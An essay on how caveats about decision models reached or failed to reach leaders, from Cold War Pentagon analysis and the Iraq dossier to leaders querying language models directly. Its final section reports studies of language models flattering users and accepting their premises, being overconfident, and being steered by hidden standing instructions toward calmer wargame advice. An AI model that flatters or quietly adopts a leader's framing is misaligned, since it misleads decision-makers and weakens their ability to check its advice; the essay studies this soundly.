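GAO's *DOD Simulations* examined three computer simulations and suggested that the defence secretary explore requiring every report of a simulation's results to come with a statement about validation. Such a statement would have given the leader a caveat even when no analyst was present. GAO eventually closed the recommendation as "not implemented". The department explained that it was revising all its guidance on buying weapons.

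Paul Davis of RAND and Donald Blumenthal, a consultant to the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, reached a similar conclusion in *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991). They wrote that many combat models rested on "a base of sand" and that the Defense Department did not appreciate this. They had sent a draft to senior officials and officers in early 1990, so at least some leaders had received the warning.

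Before the Gulf War, forecasts that reportedly came from Defense Department models put American casualties at 20,000 to 30,000, according to the Dupuy Institute. The actual number was a small fraction of that. One war cannot show how accurate a model is on average, and these forecasts erred on the side of caution. But the miss complicates the claim that people close to a model know its limits best, because analysts can know that a model is untested and still not know how wrong it will be, or in which direction.

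### Model brokers

Some of these problems arise because building a model and explaining it are different jobs. Meadows and Robinson, writing about computer models and their users, consider the hypothesis that modelling takes remarkable technical ability, while conveying the results takes skill in communication and personal relationships. Analysts also tend to judge a study by its technical quality, while decision-makers tend to judge it by its practical results, according to *Pitfalls of Analysis*, a collection edited by Majone and Quade.

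In their 1976 book on models in policymaking, Martin Greenberger, Matthew Crenson and Brian Crissey used the term "model broker" for someone who bridges this gap. A broker understands both the model and the leader's problem, and can put the leader's questions to the model and bring back the answers. Unlike the modeller, the broker need not have built the model, and so is freer to criticise it.

Kent often acted as a broker. In the late 1950s, General Glen Martin kept asking his analysts "what if" questions about whether American bombers could get through Soviet defences. Each answer took days and prompted further questions. Kent's group brought in programmers from IBM and built a computer model that could answer in about three hours. The model contained chance events, so the group ran it ten times for each question and printed the median result, in a simple format for generals and a more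 complicated one for analysts. A median alone does not show how much the ten runs differed.

Martin wanted to explore a problem by asking questions as they occurred to him, as a leader can now do with a language model. He was impatient with the people who ran the decision model because they slowed him down, but they also decided which of his questions it could answer.

### When an analyst's doubt changed a decision

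Two episodes in Kent's memoir clearly support the second premise, that analysts' warnings made leaders trust a model less.

The first began in 1962, when the army presented Brown with a study of Nike-X, a proposed system for shooting down Soviet missiles. The study assumed that the Soviets would fire two missiles at each target, each carrying one warhead and nine decoys that American radar could not distinguish from the warhead. The defenders would fire two interceptors at each of the 20 objects, using exactly the 40 interceptors that each site had. Since an interceptor had a 50% chance of hitting, two would stop a warhead 75% of the time, and the site would stop both warheads 56% of the time. The study showed that Nike-X would save a significant number of lives.

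Kent noticed that the army's study had given the United States the last move. In the study, the Soviets chose their attack, and the Americans then arranged their defences to match. In reality, the Soviets would watch the Americans build the sites and could then attack undefended cities, or send a third missile, which would certainly get through because the site would have run out of interceptors. Kent was new and said nothing during the briefing, but afterwards he explained the problem to Brown's deputy, who took him straight to Brown. Brown called the army back and said he could not use the study to decide on Nike-X.

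Kent found a replacement in the work of Robert Prim and Thornton Read, two analysts at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and brought it to Brown. They proposed spreading interceptors so that each attacking warhead would do the same expected damage wherever the Soviets aimed it, leaving no weak spot. In Kent's example using this method, the Soviets needed 1,000 missiles instead of 400 to destroy half of what the United States wanted to protect. But if the radar could not recognise decoys, the defence needed around 11,000 interceptors.

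In the second case, the air force's missile office wanted to give the Minuteman missile a more powerful warhead and a more accurate guidance system. It claimed that together they would nearly double the number of Soviet silos the force could attack. Kent confirmed the claim but also estimated the effect of each improvement separately. The guidance system would increase the number of silos by 44% and the warhead by 37%, but the warhead would cost about six times as much. The air force's leaders approved only the guidance system. Under a later chief of staff, the air force went ahead with a new warhead anyway, which ran far over budget and was less powerful than planned.

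The change from zero to one warhead per silo is arguably a third case. Kent's team told Brown and Enthoven that nobody could predict how a nuclear war would unfold, and they gave up a figure that depended on such a prediction. But this doubt was about a planning assumption more than a model's output.

In a fourth episode, a navy study in the early 1970s concluded that Soviet submarines would "never" find and sink an American missile submarine. A colleague of Kent's took the navy's own probabilities, simulated many encounters one at a time, and found that the Soviets occasionally succeeded. Kent says officials were impressed, but he does not identify a decision that changed. He admits that he challenged the navy's figures partly because the navy kept publishing studies of how vulnerable air force missiles were.

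Doubts also failed to change decisions. In 1960, the army and navy objected to the damage estimates behind the first integrated plan for nuclear war. They thought, for example, that fewer bombers would get through than the air force claimed. To get around these objections, Kent, then a colonel, devised a way for the air force to present the plan purely as a list of which weapon was assigned to which target, and to treat its likely effects separately. The commander in Omaha asked the other services for changes to the list and accepted them all. He could then tell the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, that nobody disputed the plan itself. Gates heard the objections to the damage estimates and approved the plan without resolving them.

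A few years later, three analysts from McNamara's office sent him a report that criticised about ten of the assumptions behind the same war plan. One was the decision to aim 200 warheads at a suspected missile-defence complex near Tallinn in Estonia, five at each of 40 sites. The analysts called this "ridiculous". The air force chief of staff told Kent to find serious flaws in the report, and Kent chose this criticism.

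He imagined an attack with 1,000 warheads. Some would go first to destroy interceptors, so that more of the others could get through. He assumed 15 interceptors at each site, each with an 80% chance of hitting, and found that sending four or five warheads per site was best. But intelligence had estimated the interceptors' effectiveness at 20% to 80%, so he had used the top of the range. The last column of the table repeats his calculation at 20%.

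| Warheads aimed at each site | Warheads reaching other targets if interceptors are 80% effective | Warheads reaching other targets if interceptors are 20% effective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 880 |
| 1 | 602 | 938 |
| 2 | 654 | 916 |
| 3 | 684 | 879 |
| 4 | 696 | 840 |
| 5 | 694 | 800 |

At 20%, one warhead per site is best, or 40 in all instead of 200. Kent argued that planners should prepare for the worst case, which is a reasonable rule but not the only one. At either end of the range, two warheads per site would do at most 42 warheads worse than the best choice, while five per site could do 138 worse. The critics therefore had a point, though "ridiculous" was too strong. They could have made it by challenging Kent's assumptions, as he expected them to, but they said they were "not going to get in a numbers game". Their report went no further, and its other objections were dropped with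 it, although Kent had not refuted them.

The evidence consists of two clear cases and one arguable one, all from the memoir of Kent, the analyst who won the arguments. People remember their victories, and the Pentagon commissioned a great many studies in these years, so the cases show that a warning could work but not how often it did. It also matters that both warnings came from Kent, who had no stake in either programme and worked for the people making the decision. The army and its contractor ran the Nike-X model and did not point out the last-move problem, and the missile office did not separate the warhead from the guidance system.

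Kent could also raise a leader's trust when it was too low. In the late 1960s, the air force reported to Congress that a new bomber-launched missile was "required" to fly 37 nautical miles, but the figure was the manufacturer's forecast of its range. When the forecast fell to 33, a congressman said the missile could not meet its requirement and the Pentagon should cancel it. GAO's auditors agreed. Kent told a hearing that the missile needed to fly only 23 miles for the bomber to stay out of sight of Soviet radar, and the congressman dropped his objection.

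The leaders in these stories were unusually good at judging a model. McNamara had taught at Harvard Business School and done statistical work for the army air forces in the Second World War. Brown, a physicist, checked Kent's Tallinn calculation number by number. Another time, Kent showed him a formula that justified 550 Minuteman silos and 1,650 warheads, which was what the Pentagon already planned to buy. Brown called it clever, "maybe too clever", because a different threat would give a different answer. He was right, since the formula would give about 830 silos if the Soviets attacked with 50% more warheads. A leader without Brown's training would probably have needed another analyst to point this out.

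## How caveats were lost with analysts in place

Glenn Kent's doubts about Nike-X went through one person, a deputy, before they reached Harold Brown. Most analysts' findings pass through more people, and any of them can leave out the doubts, often just because the leader wants a short answer. This is the main objection to the premise that analysts told leaders about a model's limits.

### Uncertainty absorption

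In *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon (1958) used the term "uncertainty absorption" for passing on a conclusion without the evidence and doubts behind it. Suppose a tax analyst runs a model 20 times with different assumptions and finds that a tax cut would cost between £2 billion and £6 billion. She writes "about £4 billion, depending on how people respond". Her head of unit, who has one page for six proposals, writes "about £4 billion". The minister's office puts "£4 billion" in a table.

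Each person in this chain saved the next one time, and nobody lied. A minister could not read all 20 runs of every model and still have time to make decisions. But a minister who sees only the £4 billion figure cannot recover the range behind it, and so has to trust the people who summarized the results. March and Simon pointed out that this gives those people influence, because whoever first turns the evidence into a conclusion determines what everyone above them will treat as fact.

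### How quickly a caveat disappears

Suppose a caveat must go through three people to reach the leader, and each has a 70% chance of passing it on. It reaches the leader 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343), compared with 49% if it goes through only two people. Even if each of the three passes on 90% of caveats, more than a quarter are lost.

The 0.7 is illustrative. The calculation assumes that the three people are equally likely to drop a caveat and decide independently, that each caveat is either passed on whole or lost, and that nobody restores a lost one. If all three instead drop the same caveats, for example because a minister dislikes ranges, the second and third people will keep every caveat that the first passes on, and 70% of caveats will arrive.

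Some caveats are also harder to pass on than others. If half are harmless and each person has a 95% chance of passing them on, and half are unwelcome and the chance is 45%, the average is still 70%. After three people, 86% of the harmless caveats would remain but only 9% of the unwelcome ones. The leader would still see plenty of caveats and might think the system was working, although nearly all the warnings most likely to change a decision had been lost.

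Direct access removes the three people, so the leader sees every caveat the model displays. This is an improvement only if the model displays the right caveat often enough. A leader whose system displays it 20% of the time is worse off than with the three-person chain, while one whose system displays it 50% of the time is better off. A single analyst who knows the model and briefs the leader in person passes on the caveat 70% of the time, which is better than either system. But these comparisons assume that the person at the bottom of the chain always knows the caveat. If that person notices it only half the time, the three-person chain delivers it in 17% of cases.

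### Vietnam's hamlet ratings

From 1967, the US Defense Department used the Hamlet Evaluation System to track how much of the South Vietnamese countryside was safe from the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. American District Senior Advisors filled in the questionnaire for each hamlet, according to a *Glossary* of the system's terms. In the original version, they graded hamlets from A to E on 18 points, nine on security and nine on development, such as schools, health and the local economy. A computer averaged the grades, and officials counted everyone in a hamlet rated A, B or C as relatively secure.

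Averaging could hide a danger that an adviser had reported accurately. Suppose a hamlet scored D on all nine security points because guerrillas came at night, but B on all nine development points because it had a new school and a clinic. Its average would be C, and its people would count as relatively secure.

An adviser also knew which hamlets he had visited that month and which he had graded on the word of a local official. Both kinds of grade counted equally in the national percentage. Researchers working for the army recognised the problem and compared advisers' ratings with those of analysts, hamlet chiefs and ordinary residents. They also examined whether a hamlet's size affected how accurately advisers rated it.

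The leaders who received the percentages wanted evidence of progress. *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) describes the ratings as one of two reporting systems that policymakers and key generals had created to measure how well their own policies were working. In late 1967, officials told the public that about two-thirds of South Vietnam's people lived in relatively secure areas. At the end of January 1968, the communists attacked cities and towns across the country in the Tet offensive. The offensive shows how little the two-thirds figure could support the claim that the war was going well. It does not prove that the ratings were wrong, because they had never measured whether the enemy could launch such an attack.

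The grades still contained real information. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, which later used them as research data, found that the killing of civilians varied with which side controlled an area, as existing theories of civil war predicted. The grades could be a fair guide to differences between places and still add up to a misleading total. This could happen without advisers suppressing anything, and a more honest adviser could not have prevented it.

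### The Soviet index of power

KGB officers, by contrast, had reasons to send their superiors alarming reports that they themselves did not believe. The main public source on the Soviet case is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report that the US government partly declassified in 2015. The board interviewed more than 75 American and British officials and read hundreds of documents.

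The KGB developed a computer model in the mid-1970s to compare Soviet and American power, and began using it in 1979. It was called VRYAN, or RYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance without such a model. About 200 employees entered the data, and the model weighted 40,000 items. The board did not know what the items were, but had heard that they reflected the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War.

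The model reportedly gave the United States a fixed score of 100. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, comfortably safe at 70, and dangerously inferior at 40. By 1984, the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The KGB reportedly sent results to the Politburo once a month.

A score like this needed at least two caveats. The first was that a modest change to the weights might have closed or doubled the gap between the score of 45 and the critical line at 40. The second, more important caveat was that the index measured strength, not intentions. Even if the Soviet Union was less than half as powerful as the United States, the Americans might have had no plan to attack. KGB analysts assumed that decisive superiority might tempt the Americans to strike, and data about Soviet labour or currency reserves could not test that assumption.

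Many of the KGB's senior specialists on the United States had serious reservations about the views of Yuri Andropov, the KGB's chief, although they reportedly agreed that a much stronger America might strike. In London, none of the political officers who worked mainly on RYAN believed that an attack was imminent. Two of them complained to their station chief that Moscow was mistaken. They also thought the station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow's demands.

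The KGB's demands for reports made it hard for officers to express doubt. In May 1981, Andropov had told a KGB conference that the new American administration was preparing for war. By February 1983, he was the Soviet leader, and KGB headquarters was instructing its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks on preparations for a nuclear attack, whether or not they had anything new. Officers could obey the order by reporting troop movements or warlike speeches, but a report that nothing was happening would have contradicted its premise. The reports then seemed to confirm Andropov's fear, because that fear had shaped what officers sent.

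It is unclear how much of this reporting went into the index, which also used economic figures from inside the Soviet government. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote that it "is not clear" how far the model drove the Politburo's thinking, and it found no sign that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the results. The board suspected that the model impressed the leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. But Andropov's warnings could also have come from his own reading of American policy, and the model's results may simply have matched it.

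Other evidence for the model is thin. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, points to an article from the period about a Soviet method that had "cataloged and computerized" the balance of forces. The Archive suggests that this may have been the computer that Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected to Britain, said was in the defence ministry. The board, however, attributed the model to the KGB.

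American analysts did not agree at first that the fear was real. In December 1983, the CIA judged that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war, according to the National Security Archive. A study the CIA published in 1997 concluded that the fear was probably genuine.

The board criticized the American side most harshly. Analysts there had also absorbed uncertainty. Two intelligence estimates in 1984 stated a strong belief that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war, although the evidence allowed other readings. In June that year, the intelligence officer responsible for warning collected the contrary facts in a memorandum, which William Casey, the CIA director, sent to President Reagan. The August estimate repeated the official position in almost identical words, but the president had at least received the contrary facts. In 1988, analysts revised their view in an annex to a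 restricted assessment that was not written for policymakers.

### Foot-and-mouth disease

During the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, Britain had experts advise ministers directly, which should have been a good safeguard if long chains of people were the whole problem. The disease spread through sheep markets before anyone detected it and eventually caused 2,026 outbreaks, according to the veterinary epidemiologist Michael Thrusfield in *Veterinary epidemiology in disease-control policy-making*. The agriculture ministry was slow to find, kill and bury infected animals. *Modeling disease spread* (Kahn, 2009) links this failure to the formation of an ad hoc group of mathematical modellers to help design a policy. The government's chief scientific adviser, David King, chaired the group, so its results had a short route to ministers.

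The modellers' work led to the "contiguous cull", the automatic slaughter of all susceptible animals on farms next to an infected one. The argument for it was that animals can spread the virus before they look ill. If vets wait for symptoms on the farm next door, that farm may already have infected others.

Many vets objected to the cull. It was automatic, so a vet who thought a river or an empty field had protected the neighbouring sheep had little room to spare them. *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, a critique by Kitching and colleagues, describes the policy as "driven by unvalidated predictive models". *Destructive tension*, by Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues, argues that traditional methods had brought the spread under control seven days before the contiguous cull began. Thrusfield co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent.

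Mansley and colleagues' timing is a strong point against the claim that the cull brought the epidemic under control, but the cull may still have helped. An epidemic is under control once each infected farm infects fewer than one other on average, but it can still take a long time to end. As an invented example, suppose 100 farms are infected and each infects 0.9 others. The disease will reach about 900 more farms before it dies out (90 + 81 + 73 and so on). If a cull reduced the infection rate to 0.6, the disease would reach about 150 more. A full comparison would also have to count the healthy animals killed on neighbouring farms. But the vets could be right that the epidemic was already shrinking, and the modellers could also be right that culling would end it sooner.

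Modellers later defended their work by testing it more strictly. In *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic*, Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008) noted that praise for the models generally rested on fairly coarse comparisons with the epidemic data, so they checked whether a model could predict which individual farms would become infected. It identified only a small share of them, but two runs of the same model agreed with each other about as rarely, because chance plays a large part in where the virus spreads. This supports using such a model to estimate the size of an epidemic under different policies, but it also supports the vets' complaint about applying the results farm by farm, since the model was a poor guide to whether a neighbouring flock was infected.

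The model was tested seven years after ministers had to choose. In March 2001 the epidemic was still under way, so nobody could have validated a model of it, and waiting for proof would also have been a decision. Ministers needed to know how the results depended on assumptions about spread, which the modellers understood, and how sheep, farms and the virus behaved in a particular valley, which the vets understood. The modellers had the more direct route to ministers, and they were not well placed to state the vets' caveats. The critiques were written after the epidemic, so they are weak evidence of how clearly ministers heard either group's doubts at the time.

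### The Iraq dossier

In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons to support its case for stronger action. The dossier drew on intelligence assessments written by people, without a computer model, from agents' reports and other sources. The case is relevant here because an official inquiry could compare the assessments with the published text and see which caveats were missing from the dossier. The inquiry's report was the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually known as the Butler Review after its chairman.

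Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials, had told ministers that it had "an unclear picture" of Iraq's nuclear programme. Salon (2004) reports that the dossier omitted this caveat and stated that Iraq "continues to work on developing nuclear weapons". The dossier also mentioned aluminium tubes that Iraq might use to enrich uranium, but left out that Iraq would first have had to re-engineer them substantially. The Butler inquiry found that the evidence overwhelmingly indicated the tubes were meant for rockets. The dossier also claimed that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. PBS (2004) reports that the inquiry found this claim too unclear to include in that form.

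Some of the doubt was already hard to see in the assessments. The intelligence committee put its main conclusions, the "Key Judgements", on the front page without degrees of confidence or minority views. It relied instead on wording such as "the intelligence indicates" rather than "the intelligence shows", a difference that Butler's inquiry thought a busy reader might miss. The inquiry also found Key Judgements that omitted qualifications given further on in the same document. John Scarlett, who had chaired the committee, later said that the front page now has a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, part of the Chilcot inquiry's report.

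The people best able to spot a weak report did not always see it. In mid-September 2002, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) circulated a report from "a new source on trial" that Iraq was producing chemical and biological agents. To protect the source, MI6 withheld the report from the relevant experts in defence intelligence, including Brian Jones and his staff. Jones objected to the certainty of the dossier's language, but his superiors, who had seen the report, thought it justified that certainty. The Committee of Privy Counsellors concluded that the dossier's assessment of chemical weapons production was stronger than the intelligence warranted. The Joint Intelligence Committee had no reason to know that the experts had not examined the report. MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003, and the man said to have supplied the information denied doing so.

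Richard Dearlove, the head of MI6, told the inquiry that he had briefed the prime minister, Tony Blair, about this source in person on 12 September. He said he had stressed that the source was potentially important but unproven. Less than two weeks later, Blair described the intelligence to Parliament as "extensive, detailed and authoritative". The inquiry thought this might have strengthened the impression that the evidence was firmer than it was.

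Blair received assessments with caveats, while members of Parliament and the public received a dossier without them, so officials did not simply keep the doubts from the leader. Butler called the omission of the committee's warnings "a serious weakness", RFE/RL (2004) reported, but his inquiry found "no evidence of deliberate distortion", according to the Arms Control Association. Blair told Parliament that "no one lied, no one made up intelligence", the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported, and Dearlove later told the Chilcot inquiry that the dossier had matched what MI6 believed at the time.

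The government had also named the Joint Intelligence Committee as the dossier's author. Butler's inquiry judged this a mistake because the committee's name led people to put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear, according to The Independent. Readers took the name as a sign that careful people had checked the claims, so the intermediaries' good reputation added to over-trust. It could not have done so if the government had published the claims under its own name alone.

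### When an intermediary was a check

When Kent warned about Nike-X, he knew the model's limits, was free to report them and had a short path to the leader. In each of the later failures, at least one of these conditions was missing.

Knowledge is the hardest of the three to secure by reorganising an office, because it may be spread across more than one profession. Moving the foot-and-mouth modellers into the prime minister's office would not have taught them what the vets knew. A government can also destroy knowledge by accident, as MI6 did when it protected a source from the analysts who might have doubted him.

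The two KGB officers in London complained to their superior, and the board did not report that anyone punished them. But headquarters had asked for signs of an attack, and their station kept reporting such signs. Besides permission to voice doubts, officers in that position need a way to report "nothing found" that their superiors will accept as good work.

A short path to the leader helps only someone who has a warning to give. Vietnam's district advisers had many specific doubts, but the president could not hear from so many people, and the average of their grades could not show those doubts. Someone in Washington would have had to ask which grades were based on a visit and how the total changed when the others were left out. This sensitivity analysis needs an analyst near the leader who knows how the advisers produced the figures.

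These conditions come from a few episodes, most of them well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often intermediaries worked as a check. Meeting the conditions also does not guarantee that a leader will listen. By his own account, Dearlove knew that the new source was unproven, was free to say so and told Blair face to face. Blair still seems to have trusted the intelligence as a whole.

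## What changes when a leader asks a language model directly

An analyst who ran a decision model for a leader did at least six jobs. When the leader asks a language model instead, the leader has to do some of these jobs and the language model does others. People at the company that developed the language model handle some in advance, and nobody does the rest.

| Analyst's task | Who does it when a leader asks alone |
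|---|---|
| Framing the question | The leader |
| Choosing the model | The leader picks a product, and its maker settles the rest |
| Checking the inputs | The language model, usually with nobody checking its work |
| Varying the assumptions | The leader, who has to think of it |
| Spotting out-of-range questions | The language model, unreliably, and otherwise nobody |
| Reporting doubt | The language model, in the way its developers trained it to |

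### Framing the question

Glenn Kent would not "look at" 18 issues in nuclear strategy until somebody had turned them into a problem he could analyse. A leader working alone has to define the problem without an analyst's help. Suppose a president asks which sanctions would make a hostile government back down. The president has assumed that some sanctions would work, and hasn't said what counts as backing down. An analyst would probably raise both points before running a model.

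Language models tend to accept the framing of a question. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) compared eight models' replies to about 3,000 requests for personal advice with replies written by people. On average, the models accepted the asker's framing in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for people. For example, one asker had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding and wanted to become more fearless. A person replied that fear was a good ally, while GPT-4o offered strategies for becoming fearless. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi and Hao, 2026) found that two newer models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, became more likely to accept a user's premises as a conversation about relationships went on.

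Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that such tests may penalise good manners. When they made human replies more receptive without changing the conclusions, the replies scored as more sycophantic. The objection is stronger against measures of warmth than against tests for accepting a false premise, which changes the content of an answer as well as its tone. But the 90% figure comes from personal advice, which differs greatly from sanctions policy, so it is a poor guide to how often a language model would accept a president's premise.

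A language model could also ask the president what "back down" means. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions.

### Choosing the model

The Treasury's analysts would not have used their tax model to predict a war. A leader can ask the same language model about taxes and about war, and so never has to ask which model suits which question. The leader still has to choose between products, but may do so by using whichever one is already on their phone.

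Two leaders facing the same crisis could get quite different advice if they ask different language models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an earlier comparison of seven models on 400 geopolitical scenarios, in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct recommended escalation far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (Army Times, 2025) reports that Benjamin Jensen, a researcher on strategy and wargames, told Defense News that nobody had sufficiently tested most of the commonly used models on strategy and statecraft.

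A careful buyer would also have to decide whether to prioritize accuracy or calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

### Checking the inputs

Language models can do much of this work faster than staff. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an article in the newsletter Telling the Future, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. He describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, a language few ministers' aides can read, for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

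The systems also make mistakes that an attentive analyst would catch. They cannot always read web pages that people can. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that some systems treated open questions as settled and gave near-certain forecasts. One system lost 80 points on a single question because of a unit error. A leader could catch such errors by opening the sources behind an answer, but the leader was hoping to avoid that work.

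### Varying the assumptions

Direct use could help most by shortening the wait for answers to "what if" questions. General Glen Martin had to wait about three hours for each answer, even after Kent's group had built him a computer model. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland, which works on defence problems, now has a tool that produces answers in about a minute.

Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* lets players use AFSIM, a government-owned simulation that uses physics to calculate the results of military moves, through a language model. A player says in plain English where to attack or defend. The software turns this into commands, the simulation runs them, and the language model reports the result in ordinary language. If the result looks wrong, the player can go back a turn and try something else. The laboratory offers the tool to "analysts, planners, and even novice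 users". It also set up a centre for such work, GenWar Lab, announced in October 2025 (Johns Hopkins APL, 2025).

A formal model still calculates the outcome here, which is better than a language model's own guess about who would win a battle. But the user may not see how the software interpreted an order. "Defend the strait" has to be turned into particular ships in particular places, and someone who knew AFSIM could say whether that was done sensibly and whether anyone had tested the simulation on that kind of fight. The developers do not claim that the tool replaces such people. Kevin Mather, who heads the lab, told Defense News that AI can offer "70% to 80% solutions" that speed up learning, Army Times reports. In AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*, he and his colleague Kelly Diaz said that studies lasting months would still have a place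 because they are much more detailed. Diaz also suggested that experts with decades of experience could put a problem into the tool instead of arguing about it. That would save time, but during such an argument an expert might point out that the study gives one side the last move.

Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, argues that the chat format discourages people from varying assumptions. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, simulated households prefer to have some neighbours of their own type. Users could change the strength of this preference, run the model many times and see that even a mild preference was enough to produce segregation. In a chat, a policymaker more naturally describes one scenario, reads one answer and judges whether it sounds right. Chen supports this with reasoning rather than an experiment, and the problem may come more from the chat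 interface than from the use of ordinary language. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a system, designed with emergency planners, that lets policymakers steer a simulation of over 12,000 people in ordinary language and then compare casualty rates across runs.

The answer can change even when the assumptions stay the same. Elbaum and Panter had a small language model play eight nations through 14 simulated days, and repeated the game ten times with the same settings. The escalation scores ranged from about 1 to 12. A leader who asked once would have seen only one of those scores. Kent's group ran its bomber model ten times per question for the same reason.

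### Spotting out-of-range questions

The Treasury's model could estimate only taxes, so an analyst could see when a reform was unlike anything the model was built for. A language model will produce an answer to nearly any question, which makes its limits harder to find.

Language models often don't point out these limits themselves. *AbstentionBench* (2025) included questions that lacked the necessary evidence, contained false assumptions or had no agreed answer. Even the best models of the time often gave definite answers to them. Training models to reason step by step improved their accuracy but made them worse at declining to answer.

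A model can also decline too often. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test that penalises wrong guesses, GPT-6 Astra has the top score of 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, although Fable answers the most questions correctly (67%). The tiny MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate of false answers, at 1%, but a leader would learn little from it because it presumably declines to answer most of what it does not know.

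Unsolved problems in mathematics are a hard test of how well a model can predict what it can solve, because it cannot look up the answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in one branch of geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. They excluded 13, mostly because the problem was already solved or badly stated. For the other 87, the model estimated an average 62% chance of success, and it solved nine, or 10%.

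The model's estimates were still informative. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance of solving (24%), but only 5 of the other 70 (7%). Someone who had seen these results could tell a leader to ignore the percentages and use the estimates only to rank the problems. Without that advice, a leader would take 75% to mean a three-in-four chance of success. However, the model made these estimates before it tried the problems, and it may judge a finished answer more accurately.

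### Reporting doubt

A leader who asks a language model directly sees its caveats without relying on several people who might drop them. The leader can also ask how sure the model is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, the newest from 2025, how sure they were of their answers. The models were 88% sure on average and right 79% of the time.

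That nine-point gap hides a larger problem, which is that the models were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. When they had to guess someone's age at death to within a year, they estimated a 34% chance of being right, but the true chance was under 10%. Overconfidence on hard questions matters more to leaders, who seldom need much help with easy ones. But models trained to reason step by step were off by only about 4 percentage points on average in their confidence on this task, compared with 15 for the others. Two of the models in *ConfidenceBench* were also better calibrated than its human tester.

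The form of an answer can make a leader discount its caveats. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that flattering answers raised users' trust in the model. Fluent prose makes a guess read as smoothly as a well-supported estimate. A leader also cannot follow a language model's hidden reasoning number by number, as Harold Brown did with Kent's Tallinn calculation.

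### The people the leader never meets

Some of the analyst's influence moves to the people who train the language model and write its standing instructions, the text that the software adds to a conversation before the user's question. They affect how readily the model challenges a premise and how its answers convey uncertainty. They therefore do part of an intermediary's work before the leader asks anything.

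Elbaum and Panter measured how much a few lines of instructions can change a language model's behavior in a wargame. The average escalation score was 6.37. It fell 28%, to 4.61, when they told the model to write down how it would balance its objectives against the risk of provoking an adversary. When they told it to write about ways to de-escalate, the score fell 57%, to 2.76, and the model stopped using nuclear weapons. Each addition was under 50 words, in a prompt of about 1,800. They used one small model with little safety training, so the effect on a system like ChatGPT might be smaller.

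Elbaum and Panter conclude that users can easily control escalation, and that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But their result also implies that a president who receives calm advice cannot tell whether the facts support it or whether somebody instructed the model to give it.

Training also matters. In the earlier wargame study that Elbaum and Panter partly repeated, the model that escalated most was the only one not trained on people's ratings of its answers. But Cheng and colleagues found that collections of preferred answers used in training reward sycophancy. Training on people's ratings may therefore make a model less likely to escalate but also more sycophantic, and a leader would want only the first effect.

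The leader cannot call in the model's developers to explain an answer. The developers also serve many leaders at once, so one bad instruction they give the model could mislead several governments. A government that runs its own version of the model can write some of the instructions itself. The officials who write them become intermediaries whom the leader can at least question.

### What an analyst's warnings are worth

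In an invented example, a leader asks a language model 100 questions. Eighty are routine, and the model answers 90% of them correctly. Twenty are out of range, and it gets 40% of those right. If the leader always follows the model, 80 answers are right (72 + 8).

Now an analyst reads the questions and flags those that look out of range. The analyst catches 14 of the 20 out-of-range questions but also flags 8 of the 80 routine ones. The leader settles the 22 flagged questions by other means, such as asking specialists, and gets 65% of them right.

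- Flagged questions: 22 × 0.65 = 14.3 right
- Routine questions left to the model: 72 × 0.9 = 64.8 right
- Out-of-range questions that the analyst missed: 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 right

The total is 81.5 right answers, only 1.5 more than before, because the 14 good warnings add 3.5 and the 8 false alarms lose 2. The larger benefit is to calibration. The model is right on about 86% of the unflagged questions (67.2 of 78), compared with 80% of all questions, so the leader has more reason to trust its unflagged answers.

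Suppose a new version of the model gets 65% of the out-of-range questions right. Always following the model now gives 85 right answers (72 + 13), while using the analyst gives 83. The specialists are no better than the model on out-of-range questions and are worse on routine ones, so the good warnings gain nothing and the false alarms still lose 2 right answers. With these numbers, the analyst stops adding right answers once the model's out-of-range accuracy passes about 51%.

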